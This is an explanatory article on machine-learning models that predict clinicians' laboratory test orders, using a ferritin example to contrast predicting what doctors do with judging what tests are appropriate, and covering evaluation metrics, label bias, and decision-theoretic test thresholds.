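# Predicting what clinicians do and what they should do in medical test ordering

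## Ordering a test, and learning from the record of orders

Test ordering is when a clinician decides which tests a patient will have, such as blood tests or scans. US laboratories run an estimated four to five billion tests a year, according to *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013). Researchers have trained machine-learning models on hospitals' electronic records of these orders to predict which tests clinicians will order for a given patient. Many of these researchers hope to turn the predictions into advice. Whether a prediction of what clinicians do can also serve as advice about what they should do is a separate and harder question.

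### From suspicion to record

Before ordering a test, a clinician usually listens to the patient's symptoms, examines the patient, reads the notes, and forms an idea of what might be wrong. The clinician then picks a test whose result could change that idea or the treatment, and enters the order in the electronic health record. For a blood test, someone draws blood, the laboratory analyzes it, and the result goes into the same record with a date and time.

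Habit also affects ordering. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, a review covering the process from the choice of a test to the use of its result, lists two common sources of unneeded orders: routine panels, which bundle many tests into one request, and repeat tests done too soon.

The record captures orders and results well, but it often omits the suspicion that led the clinician to order the test. A test that nobody ordered leaves no entry, so the record can look the same whether the clinician considered the test and decided against it or never thought of it.

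### The ferritin example

Suppose a 60-year-old man tells his doctor that he is tired all the time. The doctor orders a complete blood count, a cheap and very common test that counts and measures the cells in a blood sample. His haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, is slightly low, which means he has anaemia. His red cells are also smaller than usual and more uneven in size.

All of this suggests iron deficiency but doesn't prove it. No single finding on a blood count can establish or exclude the condition, as McDermott, Dighe and colleagues (2023) note in *Using Machine Learning to Develop Smart Reflex Testing Protocols*. The usual next step is to measure ferritin, an iron-storing protein whose level in the blood reflects the body's iron reserves. A low ferritin makes the diagnosis nearly certain, so someone has to decide whether to add a ferritin test to the blood count.

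In September 2026 the American Society of Hematology released new standards for what counts as low ferritin (*ASH Sets New Standards for Diagnosing Iron Deficiency*, 2026). *Millions More Americans Could Be Diagnosed With Iron Deficiency* (James, 2026) reports that the cut-off for most adults is now 30 nanograms per millilitre, where many organisations had used 15. The cut-off is 50 for women with heavy menstrual bleeding and 100 for some patients with cancer or inflammatory bowel disease. In *Why ASH's New Guidelines Raise Ferritin Thresholds, With Jacquelyn Powers, MD, MS* (Powers, 2026), the chair of the guideline panel argues that the cut-offs in common use miss many patients who could benefit from treatment. A man with a ferritin of 25 could have been classed as normal in August and could now be classed as iron deficient. Laboratory archives hold many results from before the change.

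If the doctor does not order the ferritin test, the man may stay tired. *Iron Deficiency in Adults* (2025), a review in *JAMA*, reports that 14% of American adults have iron deficiency and lists fatigue, poor concentration, restless legs and worsening heart failure among its effects. The greater harm may be that the doctor misses the cause of the deficiency. *Iron Deficiency Anemia* (Latimer, Baci and Layne, 2025) attributes 94% of cases of iron deficiency anaemia to recurrent blood loss, and recommends endoscopy, a camera examination, of both the upper and lower gut for men and postmenopausal women with the condition. A man of 60 may be bleeding from an ulcer or a bowel tumour, and without a ferritin result his doctor may not look for either until much later.

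An unnecessary ferritin test does little immediate harm. The laboratory can usually run it on blood it already holds, so the patient does not need a second needle. McDermott and colleagues list later harms, including false positive results, anxiety, further investigations and sometimes inappropriate treatment. A physician may also overlook an important result among unneeded ones. For a patient with a misleadingly low ferritin, the further investigation might be an endoscopy, and the treatment might be iron tablets. Latimer and colleagues report that side effects lead about half of patients to take these tablets less consistently.

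### Reflex testing

In reflex testing, the laboratory automatically adds a follow-up test on the same sample if the first result warrants one, without waiting for the doctor to decide. The standard example is thyroid testing. A clinician orders TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland, "with reflex". The laboratory measures TSH and, if the value is abnormal, also measures free T4, one of the hormones the gland produces.

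Without this arrangement, the clinician can order both tests at the start, which gives many patients a free T4 test they don't need, or order TSH alone and add the free T4 later, which means it may be done late or not at all.

Reflex protocols generally use if-then rules, which work better for thyroid tests than for iron tests. At the time of writing, McDermott and colleagues knew of no laboratory that added a ferritin test based on a blood count alone. They attributed this to the limits of if-then rules, since the decision to add ferritin depends too much on the rest of the patient's history. They proposed letting a machine-learning model decide instead.

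### How often clinicians order too much or too little

Overtesting is ordering tests that should not be ordered, and undertesting is failing to order tests that should be. *Overtesting and undertesting in primary care* (O'Sullivan, Albasri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on both up to October 2017. It took 103 measurements, 62 of overuse and 41 of underuse, from 63 studies of 357,171 adult patients in 15 countries. The rates ranged from 0.2% to 100%, too widely for an average to mean much. Echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart, had high rates of both, with underuse from 54% to 89% and overuse from 77% to 92%.

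Clinicians can order one test both far too much and far too little, because the wrong patients may be getting it and because the two rates are often shares of different totals. The most quoted figures on laboratory tests, from Zhi and colleagues, are shares of different totals. Pooling 42 studies from 1997 to 2012, they found that 20.6% of the tests clinicians ordered lacked an indication (a recognised reason to test), and that clinicians had failed to order 44.8% of the tests for which there was one.

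Underuse and overuse rates have different denominators. Suppose 100 patients should have a ferritin test, and clinicians order it for 55 of them and for 14 people who do not need it. Underuse is then 45 of the 100 patients who need the test, or 45%, and overuse is 14 of the 69 tests ordered, or about 20%. *An Automated Clinical Laboratory Decision Support System for Test Utilization* repeats the 2013 figures for overuse and underuse as errors that happen 20.6% and 44.8% "of the time", which leaves out the denominators. The underuse figure is also much less reliable, since it rests on 18 measurements, compared with 114 for overuse.

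More recent figures cover only overtesting. Smart, Schreier and Singh (2025), in *Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, examined 2019 US insurance claims for four common tests, including vitamin D and cholesterol panels. Of the 60.5 million people who had at least one of these tests, 23.8% were tested too often.

The measured rate of overuse depends heavily on the criteria used to judge it. O'Sullivan and colleagues accepted only studies that measured ordering against a national or international guideline. Smart and colleagues took their permitted frequencies from guidelines, the medical literature and the recommendations of payers, who have an interest in fewer tests. The audits that Zhi and colleagues pooled drew their criteria from the literature or from guidelines, and some relied on the judgment of expert reviewers. Among these audits, overuse was 44.2% when every test without a clear reason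 for it was counted, and 12.0% when only tests with a clear reason against them were counted.

These rates measure how often clinicians depart from a rule or an expert's opinion, not how many patients a missing test would have helped or an extra one hurt. *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care*, the protocol for a review of the subject, points out that for an individual patient this may become clear only later, and in many cases never. The figures are good evidence that clinicians often omit tests they should order and order tests they should not, by the profession's own standards, but weak evidence of exactly how often.

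### Learning from past orders

Supervised learning builds a prediction rule from past cases where the answer is already recorded. Each case has features, which are the facts the model may use, and a label, which is the recorded fact it learns to predict. In the ferritin example, each case is one blood count, and the features are the patient's age and sex, the blood count values and earlier laboratory results. The label is 1 if the laboratory ran a ferritin test at the same time as the blood count or within the next 30 days, and 0 otherwise.

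Labels can be much coarser than this. In *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026) labeled a visit 1 if clinicians ordered any of 20 common tests or panels. Their features included vital signs, arrival by ambulance, insurance type and the patient's main complaint as staff typed it.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels. The researchers then test the model on patients kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on its training cases just by memorising them.

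For a new patient, the model produces a predicted probability between 0 and 1. Before a laboratory can act on it, people have to choose a decision threshold, such as "add a ferritin at 0.30 or above". In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Automated Recommendation System for Clinical Laboratory Tests*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2020) show how much this choice affects a model's suggestions. They trained a model on test orders for heart patients in Taiwan. With the threshold at 0.01, the model picked out 99% of the tests that clinicians had ordered, but only 24% of its suggestions matched an order. At 0.35, it picked out 67%, and 56% of its suggestions matched.

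### Scoring the predictions

The usual measures all come from a table that sets predictions against labels. The ferritin model of McDermott and colleagues supplies realistic numbers. They trained and tested it on 288,427 blood counts from Massachusetts General Hospital and its health centres, and a ferritin accompanied or followed 12.2% of the counts. At one possible threshold the model flags 51% of the counts with a ferritin order and correctly passes over about 80% of the rest. Scaled to 1,000 blood counts, that gives:

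| | Ferritin ordered | Ferritin not ordered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at or above threshold | 62 | 176 | 238 |
| Model below threshold | 60 | 702 | 762 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of cases with the label that the model flags, here 62 of 122, or 51%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the label that the model does not flag, here 702 of 878, or 80%. *Positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that have the label, here 62 of 238, or 26%.

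Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the label is. If clinicians ordered ferritin after half of all blood counts, it would rise to about 72% at the same sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy can mislead for a similar reason. A useless model that never flagged anybody would be right 878 times in 1,000, while the model in the table is right only 764 times.

A simple if-then rule is a fairer comparison. McDermott and colleagues tested one that flags every patient with small red cells or a low haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells). It also caught 51% of the orders, but its specificity was only 63%. In 1,000 blood counts, it would flag about 325 patients without an order, compared with 176 for the model.

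Two further measures do not depend on a single threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with the label than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ferritin model scored 0.731 and the emergency department model of Zhang and colleagues scored 0.83.

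*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients with a prediction of 0.30 have the label. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities would make every prediction too low but leave the AUROC unchanged. The ferritin model was generally well calibrated.

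### One probability, two questions

Suppose a model of this kind gives the tired 60-year-old a probability of 0.40. If the model is well calibrated, clinicians order a ferritin test for about 40 of every 100 patients with that score. A laboratory that adds a ferritin test to his sample because of the score is treating a prediction of what clinicians do as a sign that he should have the test.

Researchers differ in how carefully they distinguish the tests clinicians order from the tests they should order. Zhang and colleagues state that their label captures whether testing took place, not whether it was clinically appropriate. Islam and colleagues also trained their model on past orders, so it identified the tests that clinicians ordered, but they write in their abstract that it "identified appropriate laboratory tests with 99% sensitivity".

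A *behavioural model* estimates how likely clinicians are to order a test for a patient with a given record. An *appropriateness model* estimates whether the patient should have the test, by a stated standard. Either could give the man a score of 0.40, so readers need to know which kind of model produced the score to interpret it.

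## What a model trained on past orders predicts

The tired 60-year-old's score of 0.40 comes from a training procedure, and that procedure fixes what the number means.

### What the training objective rewards

Many models of this kind learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy. Let *y* be a patient's label (1 with the test, 0 without) and *f* the model's output. The penalty for that patient is

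−[*y* log *f* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*)]

If the patient had the test, only the first term counts, and the penalty is −log *f*. The penalty for an output of 0.9 is then 0.11, compared with 2.30 if the patient did not have the test, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

Now take all the patients who share one record *x*, and let *p* be the share of them who had the test. If the model gives them all the output *f*, the average penalty is

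L(*f*) = −*p* log *f* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

The slope of this curve is −*p*/*f* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero only where *f* = *p*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is its minimum. The output with the lowest penalty is therefore

*f*(*x*) = P(ordered | *x*)

or, in words, the probability that clinicians order the test for a patient with record *x*. This is the exact target of a behavioural model. Real models only approximate it, because few patients share exactly the same record and the algorithm has to borrow from similar ones. The probability also belongs to the hospitals and years in the training data. The same man could score 0.40 under a model from one hospital and 0.15 under a model from another, with no difference in his iron stores.

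In causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, this quantity is called the propensity score. Researchers use it to compare patients who had a treatment with similar patients who did not. A high score means that clinicians usually treat patients like this one, but researchers still have to find out whether the treatment helps.

The formula contains only labels and outputs, with no term for the test's result, the diagnosis that followed, the cost or the harm. Given the same inputs and orders, the algorithm would produce the same model whether every ferritin test in the training data had come back normal or every one had led to the discovery of a tumour.

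### Why clinicians order tests

Medical need explains many orders, though an order can have other causes. Models trained on past orders learn the link between medical need and testing. In the emergency department data of Zhang and colleagues, the odds of testing were 2.4 times as high for patients with low blood oxygen as for those without it, after adjustment for other factors.

Some orders follow habit or local routine. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) write in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that a laboratory value exists because a clinician working under local protocol and staffing judged the test worth ordering at that moment. In *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions*, which reports older work, Valko and Hauskrecht (2026) examined 335 kinds of laboratory order for 4,486 patients recovering from heart surgery. Simple patterns, such as the time since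 the last order of the same test, often predicted the next order well. A model can very easily predict a test that a ward repeats every morning, whether or not the patients need it.

Test ordering may also depend on how the patient pays. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, clinicians ordered tests at about 72% of visits by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and at 49% of visits by uninsured patients. Medicare patients are older and sicker, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, in two of the four model types they tried, insurance type shifted the predictions slightly more, on average, than blood oxygen did. If clinicians test uninsured patients less often than insured patients with the same symptoms, a model achieves a lower log loss by giving uninsured patients lower scores.

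Doctors also order tests to protect themselves against a later complaint or lawsuit (defensive medicine), and sometimes because the patient asks. They order other tests by mistake. Health Data Management's *EHR visual aid cuts duplicate orders for lab, radiology tests* describes a study of 184,694 emergency patients at a Boston hospital that added a visual cue to its ordering screen. Unintentional duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49%. This before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the cue caused the drop, but a visual cue seems unlikely to halve orders that clinicians had meant to place.

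Finally, an order can reflect hidden information, which is something the clinician knew that is missing from the model's data. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a *normal* count taken at an unusual hour. A doctor who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is probably worried about something, and that worry predicts survival better than the result does.

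All of these orders enter the training data as the same 1.

### Two groups of patients

In an invented example, group A consists of 100 patients with identical records, 30 of whom look pale and need a ferritin test. Their doctors notice and order the test for exactly those 30, but nobody records that the patients look pale. Group B consists of 100 patients at another clinic. None of them needs the test, but 80 get it because the clinic's doctors habitually add it.

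The model that minimises log loss gives everyone in group A a score of 0.3 and everyone in group B a score of 0.8. Suppose a laboratory tests every patient who scores 0.5 or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need the test | 30 | 0 |
| Patients whose doctors order it | 30 | 80 |
| Model's score for each patient | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Patients tested at a cut-off of 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
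| Doctors' mistakes | 0 | 80 |
| Mistakes at the cut-off | 30 | 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 30 of the 100 patients with a score of 0.3 had the test, as did 80 of the 100 with a score of 0.8. But its advice is worse than the doctors' own decisions in both groups. In group A it advises against the 30 tests that patients needed, and in group B it recommends the habitual test even for the 20 patients who had been spared it.

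Changing the cut-off doesn't help. At 0.3 or below, the laboratory tests all 200 patients, 170 of them needlessly. No cut-off selects group A without group B, because the model ranks the two groups the wrong way round. (A cut-off on the probability of an order is also a different thing from the test threshold, which is a probability of disease.)

Researchers would not see the problem in the usual scores. This model predicts orders with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.731 of the real ferritin model. Its AUROC for predicting need is 0.21, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, but researchers can't calculate that figure because hospital records don't show which patients needed the test.

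The model fails in the two groups for different reasons and would need a different fix for each. Every label in group A is a correct medical decision, so removing bad decisions from the data would change nothing. Recording which patients look pale would fix the model's predictions, because it could then score 30 patients near 1 and the other 70 near 0. In group B, more information only makes the model better at predicting the habit. If the 20 patients without a test all saw the same doctor, a model given the doctor's name would predict every order correctly and still recommend 80 useless tests. Correcting group B requires a different label or other evidence about who needs the test.

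Real data include both tests ordered out of habit and tests ordered for a good reason, and the ordering rate alone does not show the proportions. An 80% rate could come from habit, as in this example, or from 80 out of 100 doctors who each had a good reason. Whether agreement among many clinicians is itself evidence that a test is needed is a separate question.

### Two models of clinicians' orders

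Zhang and colleagues' emergency department model is a recent and clearly labelled behavioural model. Its data cover 13,115 adult visits from a 2021 national survey of US emergency departments. Clinicians ordered at least one of the 20 tests at 59.3% of these visits. The researchers trained four types of algorithm on structured data such as age and vital signs, on free text describing the patient's complaint or injury, and on both together. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the visits into five parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four.

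Combining the two kinds of data worked best, with an AUROC of 0.83. In one of the best versions, 75% of the predictions were right, compared with 59% if it had predicted a test at every visit. The text had by far the most influence on the predictions. Visits for an injury had much lower odds of testing, which the researchers attributed to trauma teams ordering more imaging and fewer broad blood panels.

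Zhang and colleagues, who call their work a "use-prediction study", want trials with agreed criteria for appropriate testing before anyone relies on the predictions to improve care. But they also suggest that a low predicted likelihood of testing could prompt clinicians to reconsider routine or defensive orders. In the invented example, doctors would see this prompt while ordering a test for the 30 pale patients, who have a score of 0.3. The doctors in group B would not see it, even though their orders really are routine, because that routine makes their orders likely.

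*ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes an older and much larger model, built to predict almost everything a hospital doctor can order. The researchers used the records of 57,624 patients at Stanford's hospital from 2008 to 2014. Each time a new entry appeared in a patient's record, a neural network predicted which of 1,639 possible orders would follow within a day. To imitate real use, the researchers trained the network on entries from before 2011 and tested it on entries from after 2011, where its AUROC was 0.90.

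The researchers also compared ClinicNet with the hospital's order sets, templates that committees of clinicians write for common situations such as an admission for pneumonia. At about the same recall (0.47 against 0.46), 32% of ClinicNet's suggestions matched an actual order, compared with 15% of the items in the order sets. Wang and colleagues argue that a template with low precision contains items the patient does not need, and so may encourage unnecessary testing. The comparison doesn't show this, because it counts an item as wrong whenever the doctor didn't order it, and the committee may have included the item because doctors tend to forget it. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's limitations that doctors make mistakes, so their decisions are "not a true gold standard". They considered having experts vet the decisions but judged this largely infeasible with so much data.

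ClinicNet's training objective had a twist that is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues multiplied the penalty for missing an order by a constant *w*. The same calculation as before then puts the minimum at

*f* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 9, for example, a test that clinicians order for 10% of similar patients gets an output of 0.5. A weighted model's outputs are therefore not probabilities unless someone converts them back. The weight penalises missing an order, whether or not the test was necessary, although it can look like a medical judgement that missing a necessary test is worse than adding an unnecessary one. It raises every score but does not change the ranking of patients for any one test.

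### When the inputs are clinicians' decisions too

Clinicians' decisions enter these models through the inputs as well as the label. Suppose the tired man's doctor already suspects iron deficiency and has ordered another iron test along with the blood count. A model given this order as an input will give ferritin a very high score. The prediction will usually be right, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

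Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call such inputs clinician-initiated data because they exist only when a clinician chooses to act, for example by ordering a non-routine test, prescribing a drug or making a referral. A test's result, by contrast, reflects the state of the patient's body. Their example is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A model may learn that patients with a troponin *order* often turn out to have had a heart attack. It will then predict heart attacks well because the order reflects the doctor's suspicion.

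To see how far this could go, they predicted what would happen to patients in 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals, using billing data from the first day. The bills list what staff did, including which tests they ran, but contain no results, vital signs or notes. The models also had basic facts such as age, insurance and the type of admission. They compared the AUROCs with those that another group had published for models using full medical records:

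| Outcome | First-day bills | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*Behind the paper*, the research team's account of the study, reports that the billing models had about 120 facts per patient, against 217,000 in the full records. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the full-record models used data from different patients, at only two hospitals. It shows that clinicians' actions carry enough information to predict these outcomes fairly well, but it can't show how much the full-record models relied on those actions.

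*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) offers a more telling comparison because it tested models on the same patients. It used hospital records released for a 2019 contest on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model given only the number of hours the patient had been in hospital and the number of measurements staff had taken scored 0.761. Adding the values of those measurements raised the score to 0.779. The number of hours alone gave a score of 0.728, so much of the apparent skill came from how long the patient had been in hospital.

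Another way to check how much a model depends on clinicians' judgement is to discard the predictions it makes after they have begun to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, because clinicians may recognise and treat sepsis before a patient meets its formal definition. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, give figures for two versions of a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. An early version scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning were excluded. In a similar check of an updated version, which excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or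 a culture, the range of scores fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dependence on clinicians' judgement therefore varies a great deal between models, and a model's overall score does not reveal it. Yang and colleagues add that excluding predictions also changes which patients remain, so the drop in score does not measure this dependence exactly.

Deleting the order entries from the inputs does not remove the ordering decisions, because they can still be inferred from the results. Shahin and colleagues use lactate as an example, a substance that builds up in the blood of some severely ill patients. One patient's record might contain a lactate of 4.2, another's 1.1, and a third's nothing, because nobody ordered the test. Software usually needs a number in every field, so analysts often fill the gap with a code such as −1. The −1 shows that nobody ordered the test, so the results column still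 records whether each patient's test was ordered.

Shahin and colleagues also prove that if the decision to order a test depends on what the test measures, no analysis of such a dataset can determine how much of its information comes from the values and how much from the decision to order. For example, doctors order lactate mainly when they suspect it is high. The untested patients might all have normal levels, or a few might have high levels that nobody suspected, and the recorded values would be the same in both cases. This problem does not arise for a test that every patient gets, because the decision to order it carries no information about the patient.

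Relying on earlier orders is reasonable in a model meant to predict orders, because they help predict later ones. It becomes a problem when the prediction is offered as advice. Advice to order a test is useful only before the doctor has thought of the test, and at that point the most informative inputs do not exist yet. If a model scores well across all orders, much of that score may come from predictions made after the doctor had already decided.

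### Where predicting behaviour is the aim

For some tasks, a hospital needs to know what clinicians will do. A laboratory deciding how many staff and how much reagent it needs tomorrow should plan for all the tests that doctors will order, including the pointless ones. In the invented example, the scores add up to 100 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.8 = 110, which is exactly the number of orders. The model therefore forecasts the workload perfectly, even though it gave terrible advice about patients. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues likewise recommend models built on clinicians' actions for staffing, logistics and resource allocation.

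A model trained on past orders can also fill in ordering menus. Doctors normally search for each test by name, so a menu that already lists the likely ones saves them time. Wang and colleagues proposed this use for ClinicNet, and also trained a version that predicts which of the hospital's 610 order sets a doctor is about to open. Its average precision, which is higher when the right items are nearer the top of the list, was 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a list of the order sets most often used for the patient's admission diagnosis. Doctors can ignore the list and search as before, but those who read "likely to be ordered" as "recommended" are treating the menu as advice rather than a convenience.

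Hospitals can also predict how clinicians will respond to an alert. Ordering software warns doctors about duplicate tests and dangerous drug combinations so often that many dismiss the warnings without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, studied 60,399 alerts at eight hospitals. Each alert recommended cancelling a laboratory test because it duplicated an earlier one. They trained models to predict whether the clinician would accept the recommendation, so that hospitals could show alerts mainly when clinicians were likely to follow them. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* did the same for medication alerts, with predictions tailored to each physician.

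The label records whether the clinician accepted the alert, which is exactly what the hospital wants to know. But a clinician may reject a correct alert out of habit or accept a mistaken one. The medication study left out the reasons physicians typed when they overrode an alert, which might have helped distinguish considered refusals from reflexive ones. A hospital that switches off every alert with low predicted acceptance will remove many useless alerts, along with any correct ones its doctors habitually ignore.

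## What makes a test the right one to order

Ordering a test is *appropriate* if it is right for the patient, given what people could know when the decision is made. This standard is separate from what doctors actually do, so by it an alert can be correct even if every doctor who sees it dismisses it. The definition rules out hindsight, but it doesn't settle how to work out what is right or whose knowledge counts.

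### Three things that can come apart

Suppose the tired man's doctor means to add a ferritin test, takes a phone call and forgets. If a colleague asked her about it that evening, she would say at once that he should have had the test. Her actions differ from what she would endorse on reflection.

Suppose all the doctors at a clinic believe that a normal haemoglobin rules out iron deficiency. The belief is false, because the body can use up its iron stores before haemoglobin falls. A tired woman with a normal haemoglobin sees one of these doctors and goes home without a ferritin test. The doctor would defend this decision after any amount of thought, and the other doctors would agree, but it is still not what is best for the patient.

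| Case | Did the doctor order the test? | Would she endorse ordering it? | Is the test right for the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferritin test forgotten | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ferritin test omitted through a shared false belief | No | No | Yes |
| Daily blood test repeated from habit | Yes | No | No |

Hospital records show only what clinicians do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) discusses what goes wrong when people treat such records as evidence of what clinicians should do. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' recorded diagnoses, so it predicts what a radiologist would say. Its builders want the radiologist's expert judgement, which can differ from the recorded diagnosis. Research they cite suggests that radiologists may make as much as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues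 use the term "inversion problem" for the task of working back from behaviour to the judgement behind it. They argue that more data alone cannot solve this problem, because more data only improve the prediction of behaviour.

One of their examples is baseball's strike zone. The rule book defines it as a rectangle, but umpires call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. Most umpires would presumably side with the rule book on reflection, so a robot that followed their considered judgement would call the rectangle.

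The error in their knee pain example is harder to correct this way. Algorithms meant to detect knee pain usually learn from clinicians' assessments, and clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. If clinicians would stand by those assessments after careful thought, recovering their considered judgement would reproduce the error. The correction has to come from a source other than the clinician, such as patients' own reports of pain.

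Heckerman (1991) draws a related distinction in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, a book about software for diagnosing lymph-node disease. Descriptive decision making is how people decide when left to themselves, and normative decision making is how they would wish to decide. Earlier medical software imitated specialists' recommendations. Heckerman grants that this helped non-specialists and tired users, but the software also tended to copy the specialists' errors. He built his own program on decision theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

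The rules of decision theory require a person's beliefs and preferences to be consistent, but they do not require the beliefs to be true. The doctors who trust a normal haemoglobin could follow every rule and still leave the woman untested. A standard for what is best for the patient therefore needs accurate probabilities as well as sound reasoning.

### The test threshold

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used decision theory to work out when a doctor should withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing.

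Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, *H* the harm of treating someone who does not, and *c* the cost and harm of the test itself, with *B*, *H* and *c* in the same units. Sensitivity (*sens*) and specificity (*spec*) here refer to the medical test, not to a model that predicts orders.

Suppose the doctor treats everyone who tests positive and nobody else. The test then leads to useful treatment with probability *p* · *sens*, and to needless treatment with probability (1 − *p*) · (1 − *spec*). It is worth ordering if

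*p* · *sens* · *B* − (1 − *p*) · (1 − *spec*) · *H* > *c*

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *p* gives the *test threshold*, the probability of disease above which the test's expected benefit exceeds its expected cost and harm:

*p*\* = [(1 − *spec*) · *H* + *c*] / [(1 − *spec*) · *H* + *sens* · *B*]

If a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and *B* = 100, *H* = 5 and *c* = 2, the threshold is 2.5 / 90.5, or about 2.8%. For a patient with a 5% risk of disease, the left side of the inequality is 4.5 − 0.475, or about 4.0. This is more than 2, so the doctor should order the test.

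Now suppose that the patient minds the procedure three times as much, so that *c* = 6. The threshold rises to 6.5 / 90.5, or about 7.2%, and he should no longer have the test, even though his risk and the test's accuracy are the same as before. Deciding whether he should have the test therefore requires a judgment about how much the benefits and burdens matter, as well as data about disease and test results.

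The calculation assumes that untested patients go untreated, which is not always true. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, points out that where malaria is endemic and no test is available, fever alone is reason enough to treat a child. Pauker and Kassirer allow for this with a second threshold, the test-treatment threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing.

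*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives formulas for both thresholds. With *c* = 2 in the example, the doctor should do nothing below 2.8%, test between 2.8% and about 17%, and treat without testing above that. With *c* = 6, testing is never the best choice if the doctor can treat without it, because whenever the risk is high enough to justify the test, treating immediately is even better. The 7.2% threshold therefore applies only where doctors will not treat without a positive result.

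The model also implies that a test, however accurate, is worthless if its result cannot change the treatment. In an example from a National Academies report, the probability of disease after an exercise test would be 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. According to the report, many physicians would conclude that the test isn't worth doing for diagnosis.

The inputs to the formula are hard to find. Böttcher and Felder calculate *B* by multiplying the years of healthy life that treatment adds by what someone is willing to pay for each of those years, then subtracting the cost of treatment. A health service and a patient may be willing to pay different amounts. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have repeatedly tried to measure the probability at which doctors should start treatment, but haven't agreed on the best method.

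A test's sensitivity and specificity can depend on the cut-off chosen for a positive result. Ferritin, for example, is reported as a concentration, and a higher cut-off finds more iron deficiency but also gives more false positives. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the best cut-off depends on the patient's risk before the test, and that the threshold model is biased towards too little testing when it treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed.

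### Standards made by panels

Often a test has no clinical trials, or its trials aren't detailed enough to cover the variety of patients that doctors see. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a way to fill this gap with expert judgement. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) describe it in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*.

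The researchers first review the evidence and write a list of detailed patient descriptions. One for heart surgery, for example, gives the severity of the chest pain, which arteries are diseased, how well the heart pumps, the result of a stress test and the risk of surgery. Each member of an expert panel then rates the procedure for each description from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The panelists first rate alone, then rate again after a meeting where they see how the others voted and discuss the differences. Nobody presses them to agree. The procedure is considered appropriate for a description if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls in between or the panel seriously disagrees.

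The ratings resemble the threshold calculation, with experts using intuition instead of arithmetic, but they differ in two important ways. The manual defines appropriateness "exclusive of cost", so if 4 of the 6 units of *c* in the example were money, a panel that followed the definition would ignore them and approve the test for the patient with a 5% risk. The method also leaves out individual patients' preferences, an omission that *The challenge of determining appropriate care in the era of patient-centered care* criticises.

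A stricter category, necessity, covers procedures that doctors must offer to patients who fit a given description. Researchers use inappropriateness to measure overuse and necessity to measure underuse. If a procedure is appropriate but not necessary, a doctor is not wrong to order it or to leave it out.

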